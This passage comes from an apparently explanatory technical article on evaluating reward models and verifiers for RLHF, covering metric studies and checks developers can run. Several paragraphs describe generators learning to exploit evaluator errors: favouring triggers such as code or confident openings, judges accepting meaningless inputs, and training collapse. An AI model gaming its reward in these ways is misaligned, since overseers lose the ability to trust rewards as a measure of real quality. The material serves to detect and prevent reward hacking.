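If overlap matters for training, measures of separation should predict training results better than pairwise accuracy does. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* tested several measures in 2024. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models each scored the answers. For each reward model, the researchers paired every prompt's highest-scoring answer with one chosen at random from the ranking, then trained a copy of Llama on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes between the resulting models and three unmodified Llama models.

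On questions with verifiable answers, the AUC was the most consistent predictor of these votes. It correlated with them even on individual benchmarks where other measures did not, although accuracy did about as well when averaged over all five benchmarks. On pairs labelled with human preferences, plain accuracy was the best predictor. It did better than separability, which here means telling generators apart, the other meaning of the word from the first section.

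A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories predicted the votes better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a generator can exploit a weakness in any one area. But with only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and 0.80 was the highest of many correlations the researchers tried.

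The experiment also couldn't test the main reason for expecting separation to matter. DPO uses the scores only to decide which answer in a pair is better, so the size of the gap makes no difference. The reward models scored all the answers before training began, so the generator couldn't learn by trial and error to exploit their weaknesses.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the true measure of quality for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how much of the possible improvement in true quality a generator achieved when it optimized the other model's scores.

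The rank correlation between accuracy and this improvement was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy therefore helped predict the improvement, but reward models with nearly the same accuracy could produce generators of quite different quality.

The choice of test pairs mattered more than which model wrote the answers. The most informative pairs had one middling and one poor answer for best-of-N, and one very good and one middling answer for PPO. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO changes the generator more, so it soon writes mostly good answers, which the reward model must then distinguish from one another. Using more answers per prompt also improved the predictions.

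Later studies support the view that accuracy is only a rough guide. As the fifth section described, the variance of a reward model's scores predicted early gains in quality better than its accuracy did. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a generator worse than it was before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. In another experiment, a verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker raised the trained generator's result by only 0.8 points. A judge that worked through a checklist scored lower on RewardBench than specialized reward models but trained better generators.

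None of these experiments varied the overlap while keeping everything else the same. Rad and colleagues came closest in their test with random errors, where a higher $J$ led to better results. For systematic errors, Egashira and colleagues showed that neither the initial error rate nor $J$ predicts the outcome.

### Check the evaluator before and during training

A developer can start by scoring answers from the generator that is about to be trained, labelling them correct or incorrect, and comparing the average scores of the two groups within each question. If correct answers don't score higher on average, more training on these scores won't help. If they do, the developer still has to check whether the evaluator's errors share a pattern that the generator could learn.

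Reading the incorrect answers with the highest scores may reveal a shared feature, such as code, a confident opening or unusual length. The developer can then compare answers that have the feature with answers to the same questions that lack it. If answers with code have an average score of 0.9 and are right 20% of the time, while the others average 0.5 and are right 50%, training will probably make the generator write more code and become less accurate.

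An overall error rate can hide errors that are concentrated in one kind of problem. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested a mathematics checker on answers that were wrong by exactly 1, and the checker accepted 16% of them. It ignored differences of up to 0.01%, so it accepted every one of these wrong answers when the right answer was 10,000 or more and rejected the rest.

Zhang's method finds tasks with weak test suites before training. It samples 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that pass the normal tests, measures the share that fail a stricter set. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of wrongly rewarded programs during training. The wrongly rewarded programs were concentrated in a few tasks, and repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of them.

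A test before training can miss a trigger that the generator rarely uses at first. If the trigger appears in one answer in a thousand, a sample of 3,200 answers will contain only about three examples. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring the false positive and false negative rates on the generator's own answers at the start and end of training, and recording the true accuracy alongside the reward. Checking more often would reveal a problem sooner. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls, the generator is probably exploiting an error in the evaluator. Labelling 200 new answers at each check estimates accuracy to within about 7 percentage points, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline.

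Once the developer knows the trigger, retraining the evaluator can help. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers fine-tuned a judge to reject the meaningless inputs it had been accepting. Average false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the earlier collapses happened again. But a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

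Another option is to use a more reliable check for some training steps. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the faulty verifier and a correct one. When the fault had only made accuracy level off too early, using the correct verifier on every tenth step restored most of the lost progress. To prevent the collapse, they had to use it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct answers.
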